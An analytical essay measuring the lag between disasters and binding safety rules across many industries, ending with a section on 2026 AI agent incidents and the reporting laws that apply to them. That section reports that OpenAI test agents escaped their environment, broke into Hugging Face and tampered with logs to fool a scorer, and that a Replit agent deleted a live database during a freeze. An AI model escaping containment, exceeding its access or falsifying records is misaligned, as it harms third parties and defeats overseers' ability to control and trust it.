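Governments spend heavily on epidemics after an outbreak and cut back as people forget it, a pattern public health specialists call "panic and neglect". Similar cycles follow other disasters. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named flood prevention as one of two main priorities for rebuilding. Two years later, only 2% of the city's voters ranked prevention as their top concern. The questions differed, so the real drop may have been smaller.

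American spending on counterterrorism, including spending abroad, rose from $16 billion in 2001 to $260 billion in 2008 and then fell. But the domestic part's share of the federal budget declined slowly, from 2.2% in 2008 to 1.8% in 2017.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, sees nearly the opposite pattern in finance. Under her "iron law of financial regulation", Congress always responds to a financial crisis by adding a great deal of regulation. It layers new statutes on the old ones, so the rules only accumulate (Romano, 2024, *Empirical Foundations of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*).

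Both accounts can be right because they describe different policy instruments. A budget and the software attestation memo issued after SolarWinds are both fairly easy to reverse, while a statute stays in force until enough legislators vote to repeal it.

Some of the decline in spending may also be sensible. If a second disaster doesn't come, officials have some reason to lower their estimate of the risk. But a few years without a disaster are very little evidence of how likely a rare one is.

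### What researchers have measured

The clearest evidence on politics comes from gun laws. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) covers more than 20,000 gun bills proposed in US state legislatures over about 25 years. It compares states in the year after a mass shooting with other states, allowing for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

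A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in the state where it happened. Per death, its effect on bills was about 80 times that of other gun homicides. But the effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. Under Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled. There was no significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed.

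An incident can create an opportunity for new rules without determining who uses it. Public support doesn't guarantee new rules either. In one Gallup poll, 97% of Democrats and 90% of Republicans favoured background checks for all gun sales, but federal policy barely changed for decades. Guns are an unusually partisan subject. Cybersecurity used to be much less partisan, but the FCC's ruling after Salt Typhoon lasted only until a new majority could vote to reverse it.

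Attention itself has a measurable effect on government action. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002 to test whether news coverage changes what the US government does. Worse disasters get both more coverage and more help, so they looked at what else was in the news. The Olympic Games, for example, take up airtime but have nothing to do with how badly a distant country needs aid.

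Disasters that competed with other big stories received less coverage and were less likely to receive American relief. A disaster at the busiest time for news needed about six times as many deaths as one at the quietest time to have the same chance of relief. This is strong evidence that attention causes action, because the timing of competing stories such as the Olympics is almost unrelated to when disasters happen. But relief is cheap and quick to send, while adopting a regulation requires attention for much longer.

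Luzi Hail, Ahmed Tahoun and Clare Wang built a timeline of corporate scandals and regulation in 26 countries over more than 200 years. According to their summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a scandal raises public pressure and regulators then write rules. The link between scandals and regulation was stronger in some countries and periods than in others.

Another way to measure delay is to count from the date accident investigators recommended a change. The NTSB counts more than 80% of its recommendations as adopted, though some took a very long time. After two commuter trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems that could stop a train when the driver failed to, but Congress didn't require them until 2008.

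Both houses of Congress had already passed versions of a rail safety bill when a commuter train hit a freight train in Chatsworth, California, on 12 September 2008, killing 25 people. President Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act 34 days later, on 16 October. The act required railways to install positive train control, which can stop a train automatically, by the end of 2015. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railways finished in December 2020.

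### The predictors tested on the cases

None of these studies measured the time from a first incident to a binding safety rule across several industries, but the older industries and the computing cases allow a rough test. The table lists ten responses that took less than a year and ten that took longer. The lag ends at the first new rule that bound more than one company or country. For mines and cars, only federal rules count. A draft is a bill, guideline or written standard that already contained part of the eventual rule.

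| Incident | Lag | Standing authority | Draft | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air | 9 days | Yes | No | 189 |
| Colonial Pipeline | 20 days | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Flash crash | 35 days | Yes | No | 0 |
| Three Mile Island | About 6 weeks | Yes | No | 0 |
| Moselle | 73 days | No | Yes | 81 to 151 |
| Titanic, US radio act | 99 days | No | Yes | 1,503 |
| California payroll breach | 124 days | No | No | 0 |
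| Chernobyl | 151 days | No | Yes | About 30 at first |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | About 8 months | No | Yes | More than 100 |
| Thalidomide, US law | 318 days | No | Yes | Thousands, mostly abroad |
| Grand Canyon | About 17 months | Yes | No | 128 |
| SolarWinds, duty on suppliers | 640 days | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Mirai | 1 year 11 months | No | No | 0 |
| Knight Capital | 840 days | Yes | Yes | 0 |
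| Uber test car | 1,199 days | Yes | No | 1 |
| Therac-25 | 4 years 7 months | No | No | 3 |
| Heartbleed | 10 years 6 months | No | No | 0 |
| Morris worm | More than 31 years | No | No | 0 |
| Monongah | 33 years | No | For a research bureau only | 362 |
| First US car death | 67 years | No | No | 1 |

The four fastest responses all relied on standing authority. None of the eight regulators with that authority took longer than 1,199 days, whereas four of the responses without it took more than a decade. Authority is equally common in the faster and slower halves of the table, with four cases in each. It makes a very fast response possible and a very slow one less likely, but whether a regulator acts in the first month also depends on its willingness to do so.

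Drafts matter most when a legislature or a group of countries has to act. In twelve of the cases, no regulator had standing authority. Five of the six fast cases had a draft, while none of the six slow ones had a draft of an actual safety duty. Regulators with authority seem to need drafts much less, probably because they can write a short order themselves and correct it later.

The only fast law that didn't start from an existing draft followed California's payroll breach. The victims included the governor and some legislators, who probably needed less explanation of the problem as a result.

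The effect of deaths is harder to separate from the effect of having a draft, because the same five fast cases had both. Monongah killed hundreds of people, but no safety duty had been drafted, and the first one took 33 years. Log4Shell caused no known deaths, and although the EU had already announced its law, the law took another 2 years and 10 months. Two cases can't settle the question, but they suggest that a quick statute usually needs both a draft and a visible disaster.

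Most drafts exist because earlier failures produced no rule, as with the steamboat bill of 1838 and the rail safety bill of 2008. A draft can therefore predict a fast response to the next incident, but it is also a sign that responses to previous incidents were slow. Drafts are less useful for predicting the response to an industry's first visible incident, when there is often no draft at all.

A second table gives all eight candidate predictors. The weights are judgments about these cases, which are famous ones and not a random sample.

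| Predictor | A case that fits | A case that does not | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | Colonial Pipeline, 20 days | Uber test car, 1,199 days | High |
| Drafted rule | Moselle, 73 days | SolarWinds, 640 days | High for statutes and treaties |
| Clear attribution | Elixir Sulfanilamide, about 8 months | Flash crash, 35 days | Medium |
| Identifiable victims | California payroll breach, 124 days | Therac-25, 4 years 7 months | Medium |
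| Concentrated industry | Three Mile Island, about 6 weeks | Moselle, 73 days | Low |
| Industry support | Flash crash, 35 days | Salt Typhoon, 111 days | Low for speed, higher for survival |
| Cross-border harm | Chernobyl, 151 days | Heartbleed, 10 years 6 months | Low |
| Death toll | Titanic, 99 days | Monongah, 33 years | Medium |

Clear attribution matters less for a stopgap, such as the trading pauses after the flash crash, than for a lasting law. A legislature has to believe that manufacturers are responsible before it imposes duties on them, and with cars that took decades.

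Concentration can make an industry easier or harder to regulate. Officials can reach a few reactor owners by telephone, whereas they had no comparable way to reach the thousands of people who owned steamboats. But a few large firms can also organise against a rule more easily than many small ones. American car production was highly concentrated for decades before Congress regulated car design.

Industry support has little to do with how fast a rule appears if the regulator can act alone. Carriers' opposition to the FCC's ruling after Salt Typhoon probably mattered more later, when new commissioners decided whether to keep it.

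Chatham House, a research institute in London, reached similar conclusions in a study of the 2008 financial crisis, the WannaCry worm and COVID-19. It names four influences on whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how leaders frame the crisis, who has legitimate authority, whether channels for action already exist, and whether the main parties' incentives align. It argues that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but "rarely create them from scratch".

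WannaCry is a good test of whether cross-border harm leads to a fast response. In one day it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its own response to cyber crises, but little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. COVID-19 did far more harm, and the World Health Organization was there to coordinate a response, but its members adopted a pandemic treaty only in May 2025, more than five years after it declared an emergency. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

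### Fukushima

Severity does not determine the response to an accident. The Fukushima accident did not lead to a treaty, even though officials gave it the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami more than 14 metres high struck the Japanese nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Around 100,000 people had to leave the area.

Governments responded through the IAEA almost as fast as in 1986. Its members endorsed an action plan on nuclear safety on 22 September 2011, 195 days after the accident, compared with 151 days for the Chernobyl treaties. But the plan was voluntary. Switzerland later proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required owners to upgrade existing plants. The United States and Russia were among its opponents, and in February 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding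 declaration instead.

The number of deaths could partly explain why Chernobyl led to new treaties and Fukushima did not. About 30 people died in the first months after Chernobyl, while radiation killed nobody immediately at Fukushima. Three Mile Island also killed nobody and led to no treaty. Very little harm from Fukushima crossed a border, and the 1986 treaties had already filled the most obvious gap in international rules by requiring countries to warn each other of accidents.

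The cost of the proposed rule probably mattered more than either. The Chernobyl treaties cost governments little until an accident happened, while the Swiss amendment could have required expensive work on old reactors. Other fast responses, such as California's breach letters and the first duties for pipeline operators, were also cheap. Cost may be worth adding to the usual lists of predictors, which leave it out.

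Expensive measures are sometimes adopted quickly. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, even though this was enormously expensive. But the agency had the authority to act alone, and much of the world had already grounded the plane.

Individual countries were less hesitant than the IAEA's members as a group. A German law that closed eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest took effect 148 days after Fukushima. The American regulator ordered new safety measures after a year, and the EU strengthened its binding rules in 2014. The accident therefore led to binding rules only where a government or an established lawmaking body could impose them without worldwide consent.

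Japan's response also shows how much harm a fast response can do. By May 2012 none of its reactors was producing electricity, and regional power prices rose by an average of 37% over four years. Households used less heating, and Neidell and colleagues estimated that the cold may have killed 4,500 more people as a result. That figure depends on how they separated the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster, but it is far higher than the usual estimates of deaths from radiation.

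### Are laws passed in a crisis worse?

The best-known argument about quality is over the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. President Bush signed it on 30 July 2002, 240 days after the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy and 35 days after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that its accounts were false. Only three members of Congress voted against the final bill.

Romano criticized the law in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She examined four of its requirements: independent audit committees, limits on the other services that auditors can sell to their clients, a ban on most company loans to executives, and certification of accounts by top executives. Most of the published research gave little reason to think that these would prevent fraud. She argued that Congress had hardly discussed that research and had picked up old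 proposals whose supporters saw an opportunity. She proposed making the requirements optional.

This is Kingdon's theory with a more critical view of the policy entrepreneurs. They had ideas ready, and a crisis let them avoid debating whether the ideas worked.

John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, defended the act in *The Goals and Promise of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2007). He emphasised a different part of it, a new board to inspect auditors, who had previously overseen themselves. He argued that the law's costs came early and were already falling, while benefits such as less fraud and more reliable accounts would take longer to appear and be harder to measure. He conceded that regulators had applied the section on companies' internal controls too aggressively, but he wanted that fixed and the law kept.

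Romano and Coates can both be right because they were largely judging different parts of the same statute. Romano's criticism of the four requirements is persuasive, since Congress could have read the research in 2002. Her criticism is much weaker against the inspection board, which addressed an obvious conflict of interest. The long-term benefits Coates described were plausible but still mostly a forecast when he wrote.

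Mahoney doubts financial rules more broadly. In *Wasting a Crisis*, he argues that politicians blame misbehaviour in the markets to distract from their own earlier policies, and then pass reforms based on that story. He applies this argument to both the New Deal and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

Hail, Tahoun and Wang found no evidence that regulation curbed later corporate misconduct. In their data, more regulation predicted more scandals, according to the INET summary. They suggest that firms move their activities to areas the rules don't cover, or that the rules have unintended effects. They also suggest that explicit rules help regulators identify and prosecute wrongdoing, so the additional scandals could partly reflect better detection. Boiler explosions are much harder to hide than false accounts, and on American steamboats they fell below their earlier trend after the act of 1852.

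The quality of a safety law seems to depend more on the work done before the incident than on how soon afterward the law passes. The steamboat act of 1838 passed quickly and was weak. The drug act of 1938 also passed quickly, but it had already been through five years of drafting and was much stronger. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act took much longer to write than either, and open-source developers used some of that time to get a serious mistake corrected.

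Romano proposes that laws passed in a financial crisis should expire unless Congress renews them, so that lawmakers must reconsider them once they know more. The SEC's six-month trial of trading pauses worked much the same way. But an expiry date also lets opponents end a good rule by doing nothing. The federal coal mine standards of 1947 lapsed after a year, and Congress did not replace them until 1952.

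## How long is the typical lag once failures to respond are counted?

The Moselle explosion of 1838 led to a steamboat law within 73 days, but the Helen McGregor explosion eight years earlier led only to a failed bill. Anyone who traces steamboat law backwards will find the Moselle first and may never notice the Helen McGregor.

Most lists of disasters have a selection bias. Incidents are often famous because a law followed, so these lists make it seem that laws follow incidents more often and sooner than they do.

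AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) is biased toward events that led to policy because of how it defines warning signs. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for lessons about AI, describes them as events that activists use to press for policy, and adds that the resulting policies matter for decades. An event that led to no policy hardly fits that description, and most of the twelve entries did lead to some policy.

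As with steamboats and mines, the lag depends on which incident one starts from. Congress passed a law on medical experiments in 1974, two years after the public learned that researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The lag is ten years if measured from a 1964 scandal about doctors in New York who injected elderly patients with cancer cells without their consent.

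A fairer estimate has to include incidents that led to little or nothing. Three recent ones were too big to miss.

### Equifax

On 7 September 2017 Equifax, one of the three main American credit bureaus, announced that hackers had stolen personal data on about 143 million people, a figure it later raised to about 148 million. The company had failed to fix a known software flaw. Axios' *After Equifax's mega-breach, nothing changed* (2018) argued that if any breach could shock Congress into sweeping reform, this one should have.

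After the Equifax breach, members of Congress introduced bills on data security, breach notification and fines, but none passed within a year, according to American Banker's *D.C. was up in arms over Equifax breach* (2018). One would have fined a credit bureau $100 for each person affected, plus $50 for each additional piece of data. Congress did make credit freezes free in May 2018. A freeze makes it harder for a thief to borrow in someone else's name, but it doesn't make a credit bureau's computers safer.

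The industry's trade association told American Banker that the market already punished breaches. Equifax's shares had fallen from above $140 to below $100, but were back above $130 within a year.

New York acted much faster than Congress. Its financial regulator proposed rules for credit bureaus within weeks and said the breach "demonstrates the necessity of strong state regulation", according to The Post-Journal's *Cuomo Launches Cybersecurity Standards Directed At Credit Reporting Agencies* (2017). The final regulation came on 25 June 2018, 291 days after the breach was announced. It gave the bureaus until 1 November to comply with the state's existing cybersecurity rules, the law firm Hunton reported. Also in June 2018, California passed a privacy law that lets people sue a company if poor security exposes their data. Consumer Reports thought the California law was the only new one that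 could force significant changes.

The Federal Trade Commission already had a data security rule under the 1999 banking law. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle charges that included breaking that rule. In October 2021 the commission rewrote the rule to require encryption, multi-factor authentication and regular testing, and most of the new requirements took effect in June 2023.

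The lag after the Equifax breach was nine months if measured to a state rule, or 49 months if measured to a stronger federal one. Congress had still not passed a general data security law by the end of 2025.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, hospitals and banks had to stop or slow their work, although nobody had attacked them.

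The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* listed the role of regulators as something Congress might consider. In September, a CrowdStrike executive told a House subcommittee about two changes to how the company released updates, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). One change let customers choose to receive new content later, rather than be among the first to test it.

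These were sensible changes, but CrowdStrike could reverse them, and they didn't apply to its competitors. No binding American rule on how security companies test and release updates seems to have followed.

Similar failures still happen. In November 2026, Microsoft's office services went down for about a day, and the FAA stopped all departures for more than four hours. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that in both cases a routine change caused a problem that existing safeguards didn't catch.

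### COVID-19

Governments issued many emergency rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, but few were meant to prevent the next one. Such rules are hard to write without knowing whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

Some countries acted on their own. In February 2020 China banned the trade in most wild land animals for food. AI Impacts found that policy on virus research had not changed significantly by December 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for experiments that could make viruses more dangerous.

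The World Health Organization's members amended their existing health regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments mainly concern alerts and cooperation once an outbreak has started. The pandemic treaty that members adopted in May 2025 includes duties on prevention, but it didn't bind any country when it was adopted. It needs 60 ratifications, and countries couldn't sign it until they had agreed an annex on sharing virus samples.

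### Counting the cases that are still waiting

CrowdStrike had not led to a binding rule by 5 December 2026, so its lag is censored, meaning it is known only to be at least 28 months. Excluding the case would ignore those 28 months without a rule, but recording the lag as exactly 28 months would wrongly imply that a rule arrived then.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to use these incomplete records. Applied to incidents, it estimates S(t), the share still without a binding rule after time t:

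S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each time, up to t, at which rules arrived. In each bracket, n is the number of incidents still without a rule just before that time, and d is the number that got a rule at that time. A censored case counts in n until its follow-up ends and never counts in d.

The example below uses fifteen incidents, each from a different field. A rule counts if it is new, binds more than one company or country, and addresses a cause of the harm. Rules that only require accident reports or help victims don't count. The rule must be federal for American industries and international for COVID-19. This test is stricter than the one used in the earlier comparison of predictors, so some lags are longer. For example, the lag after Monongah now ends with the 1952 act, because the inspectors who gained entry to mines in 1941 could only make recommendations.

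Lags are in completed months, and "more than" marks a censored lag. Most censored lags run to 5 December 2026, but the one for the Uber case stops at the end of 2025 and the one for the Morris worm at the end of 2019.

| Incident | Rule adopted | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | 1 | 1 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1 | 1 |
| Titanic, 1912 | 3 | 5 |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 8 | 8 |
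| Grand Canyon, 1956 | 17 | 17 |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | 21 | 41 |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | More than 28 | More than 28 |
| Equifax, 2017 | 49 | 69 |
| COVID-19, 2019 | More than 83 | More than 83 |
| Uber test car, 2018 | More than 93 | More than 93 |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 126 | More than 151 |
| Steamboat Washington, 1816 | 264 | 267 |
| Morris worm, 1988 | More than 373 | More than 373 |
| Monongah, 1907 | 535 | 535 or later |
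| First US car death, 1899 | 803 | 819 |

Two rules arrived in the first month, when all fifteen incidents were waiting, so the first bracket is 1 − 2/15, or 0.867. Thirteen were waiting when the Titanic rule arrived in month 3. Multiplying 0.867 by 12/13 gives 0.800. The rest of the calculation works the same way:

| Month | Waiting (n) | Rules arriving (d) | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
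| 1 | 15 | 2 | 13/15 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.800 |
| 8 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.733 |
| 17 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.667 |
| 21 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.600 |
| 49 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.525 |
| 126 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.420 |
| 264 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.315 |
| 535 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.158 |
| 803 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of cases still being followed (n) falls by two between months 21 and 49 because one rule was adopted and CrowdStrike left the count at month 28. COVID-19 and Uber also leave the count before month 126.

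The median lag, the time at which S(t) first falls to a half or below, is 126 months, or ten and a half years. Without the four censored cases, the median of the other eleven is 21 months.

If the lag is measured until a rule is in force, Heartbleed also becomes a censored case, because the main duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act don't apply yet. The median lag rises to 267 months, more than 22 years. For the ten rules already in force, the median is 29 months.

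### How fragile is the median?

Ten and a half years is not a law of nature. The sample is small and hand-picked, and a few defensible changes move the median a long way:

| Version | Median | Rule within 1 year | Rule within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted, all fifteen | 10 years 6 months | 27% | 40% |
| Rule adopted, censored cases left out | 1 year 9 months | 36% | 55% |
| Rule in force, all fifteen | 22 years 3 months | 27% | 33% |
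| Rule in force, censored cases left out | 2 years 5 months | 40% | 50% |
| Weaker duties count too | 3 years 3 months | 33% | 47% |
| Pandemic treaty counts from adoption | 5 years 4 months | 27% | 40% |
| Moselle and Farmington replace Washington and Monongah | 1 year 9 months | 33% | 53% |

"Weaker duties" are the free credit freezes, the crash reports that NHTSA ordered after the Uber death, the amended health regulations and the 1941 mine inspections. The last row measures the lag from the final disaster before a major law instead of the first or worst one. Changing two of the fifteen incidents in this way removes the entire effect of including the censored cases.

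The median moves so much because S(t) stays at 0.525, just above a half, from month 49 to month 126. One extra rule in that period, or one fewer afterwards, can shift the median by years.

The early part of the curve is much steadier across versions. When all fifteen incidents are included, between 27% and 33% had a rule within a year, and between 33% and 53% had one within two years. These figures are also simpler to calculate because every incident in the sample is more than two years old, so they require no guesses about unfinished cases.

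Even so, they are probably too high for incidents in general. CrowdStrike and COVID-19 are famous despite the weak response, but thousands of smaller failures led to no rule and are missing from the histories. A better sample would be drawn from a complete register of incidents before anyone looked up what happened next. Accident investigators' files might work for aviation, but computing has no register that goes back to 1988.

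The method also assumes that the censored cases have the same prospects as other incidents that have waited as long, which is doubtful here. All the waits of more than 20 years that ended in a rule began before 1910, when there was often no regulator with power over the industry. A failure today is more likely to fall under an agency that can act, so the long end of the curve would overstate the lag. But the Morris worm of 1988 had still led to no rule of this kind after 31 years.

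### Rules that were coming anyway

A short lag doesn't prove that the incident caused the rule. Britain's government announced a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 17 July 2024, two days before the CrowdStrike outage. It was still amending the bill on 19 October 2026, this time to learn more about AI security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If the bill becomes law, someone compiling a dataset carelessly could easily record it as the British response to CrowdStrike.

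CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, argued that the outage called for no new European legislation, because the Cyber Resilience Act and a directive on network security already covered the problem and governments only had to implement them properly. That argument is fair, and it means that the lack of a new law after an incident isn't always a failure to respond, since earlier laws may already be closing the gap.

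Ideally, one would compare the date a rule was adopted with the date it would have been adopted without the incident. For the Titanic, the difference may be small, because Congress was already considering radio bills and would probably have passed one within a year or two anyway. The difference is harder to guess for Elixir Sulfanilamide, because the drug bill had been stalled for four years and could have stayed stalled. Such estimates are speculative, but they help distinguish incidents that produced a rule from those that only brought one forward, which cannot be done from the lag alone.

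If Heartbleed is treated as censored from the day the EU signed the Cyber Resilience Act, because the act was probably coming anyway, the median rises from ten and a half years to 22. Removing every rule that had an earlier draft would go too far, though, since a draft can remain unadopted for decades unless something prompts its adoption.

### Earlier attempts to measure the lag

Most earlier attempts choose start and end dates that make their cases hard to compare. Informal notes from 2013 on new technologies put the lag for aviation at 17 to 23 years, counting from the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903 to national rules in Britain in 1920, the Soviet Union in 1921 and the United States in 1926. But the first flight wasn't an accident, and there was little air traffic to regulate for years afterwards. These figures measure how long aviation existed without national rules rather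 than how fast lawmakers responded to harm.

The starting point is even less clear for consumer drones. The same notes suggest counting from the first major military use, or from the first year a civilian could cheaply use one for an attack. Either date is reasonable, but someone who already believes governments are slow can pick whichever gives the longer lag.

*Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* takes a better approach to nanotechnology by splitting the delay into stages. One stage runs from the recognition of a risk, rather than from the invention, to the first attempts to manage it. But this stage can end with either a voluntary scheme or a mandatory rule. For Heartbleed, the lag was 17 days to a voluntary scheme and ten and a half years to a mandatory rule, so an average of the two would mean very little.

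The most ambitious attempt is a working paper from a group that also sells services based on its research. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, proposes an index that adds three intervals: from the first documentation of a failure to a voluntary framework, from the framework to a law, and from the law to enforcement. When these are added up, the two middle dates cancel out:

(framework − documentation) + (law − framework) + (enforcement − law) = enforcement − documentation

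The stages are useful to record, but the total depends only on the first and last dates. Wedd also doesn't follow the formula for the historical cases. For Three Mile Island, the documentation is a report from October 1979 and the lag ends with a shutdown in July 1979, so the formula would give minus three months. The table gives about four months because it counts from the accident.

The end dates differ as well. The lag of four and a half months for the Boeing 737 MAX ends at the grounding, an emergency order. The lag of 82 months for the 2008 financial crisis ends when a detailed banking rule took effect, five years after the main law. For AI, the paper counts from September 2022 research on prompt injection, a way to hide instructions in text that an AI system reads, until an enforced law specifically requires protection against it. No such law existed by March 2026, so the lag was already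 more than 40 months.

If the 737 MAX's lag were also measured to the signing of a law, it would be 26 months, ending with the certification act. Wedd concludes that the lag for AI significantly exceeds the historical ones, but even in the paper's own table, two of the four historical lags are longer than AI's 40 months: the financial crisis, and the painkiller Vioxx at about seven years. AI's lag was unfinished when the paper appeared, so the 40-month figure can't show whether it will turn out to be the longest.

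## What has followed the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves, such as running code or using websites. No person told them to attack anyone.

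Members of Congress introduced bills within a week, and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. But by 5 December no new federal rule bound frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A few existing laws covered these companies, though none fit this kind of incident well.

### The intrusion and its disclosure

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it blamed an autonomous AI agent and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was.

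OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own models were responsible for the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate. They discovered the models' role the next day, and the company announced it on 21 July.

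The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and nobody was hurt. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp what that meant, so they fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume. Knight Capital's staff had similarly overlooked 97 emails. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

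OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate report the same day, which found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the two organisations about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, a far better record than investigators had for most of the Therac-25 accidents, but asked them to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July. The NTSB decides for itself what to examine after a plane crash, and AI has no equivalent investigator. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not released the exact instructions it gave the agents.

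### Which incident was first?

AI agents had caused trouble before 2026. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. That November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude models to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI carrying out most of the work. This campaign was much more serious than the Replit deletion, but people had chosen the targets, so it was easy to see it as ordinary hacking with a better tool.

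Two earlier incidents from 2026 came to light after the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes them as a May incident involving the software distribution service RubyGems and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Anthropic, Meta and Google later made disclosures of their own.

By September, campaigners were treating the incidents as one problem. In a letter to Senate leaders published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), organisations as different as Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies cited "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and asked for binding standards.

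The attack on Hugging Face is still the best candidate for the first visible incident. The RubyGems incident may have been the first failure, but it was not the first that the public heard about. Lawmakers reacted to the Hugging Face attack within days and blamed the technology, whereas after the Morris worm they had mostly blamed Morris.

The start date is less clear. The public learned on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked a company, but as far as people knew, the agent could have belonged to a criminal. They didn't learn until 21 July that a developer had lost control of its own models.

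### Laws that already existed

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, had been in force for more than six months. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced AI systems. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

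New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulated credit bureaus after the Equifax breach, will oversee it. The duties do not apply until January 2027, so New York could not have used the act in July.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. That duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking it until 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

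| Law | Signed | In force | Deadline for reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | August 2025 for reporting; August 2026 for fines | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger |

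The Illinois legislature also passed an AI law, SB 315, in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. By October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted it among three enacted state laws, all built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports. Legislators voted for all three before the attack on Hugging Face, so none of them was a response to it.

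### Did anyone use them?

No regulator seems to have brought a case under any of these laws over the incidents of 2026, partly because of how the laws define an incident.

Most categories of critical safety incident under California's law involve death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. One category, which requires neither, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If this category applied, OpenAI had until 4 August to report the attack.

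There is a reasonable case that it did apply, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had tampered with records of their own actions. But the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test, not OpenAI's security staff, and lawyers could disagree about whether that counts.

California's attorney general might find it easier to argue that a developer broke its own published plan, which is also a violation, even if no one gets hurt. But a $1 million penalty is small in an industry where investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May, according to Transformer.

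The EU's definition has a similar gap. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to a harm such as death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The act also excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack. A voluntary EU code that OpenAI signed in 2025 does cover serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them.

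According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the Australian breach. LawAI attributes this partly to uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers, and recommends reading the law more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily. Those changes would help, but a company deciding whether to report its own failure will usually prefer the narrow reading until a court or regulator rejects it.

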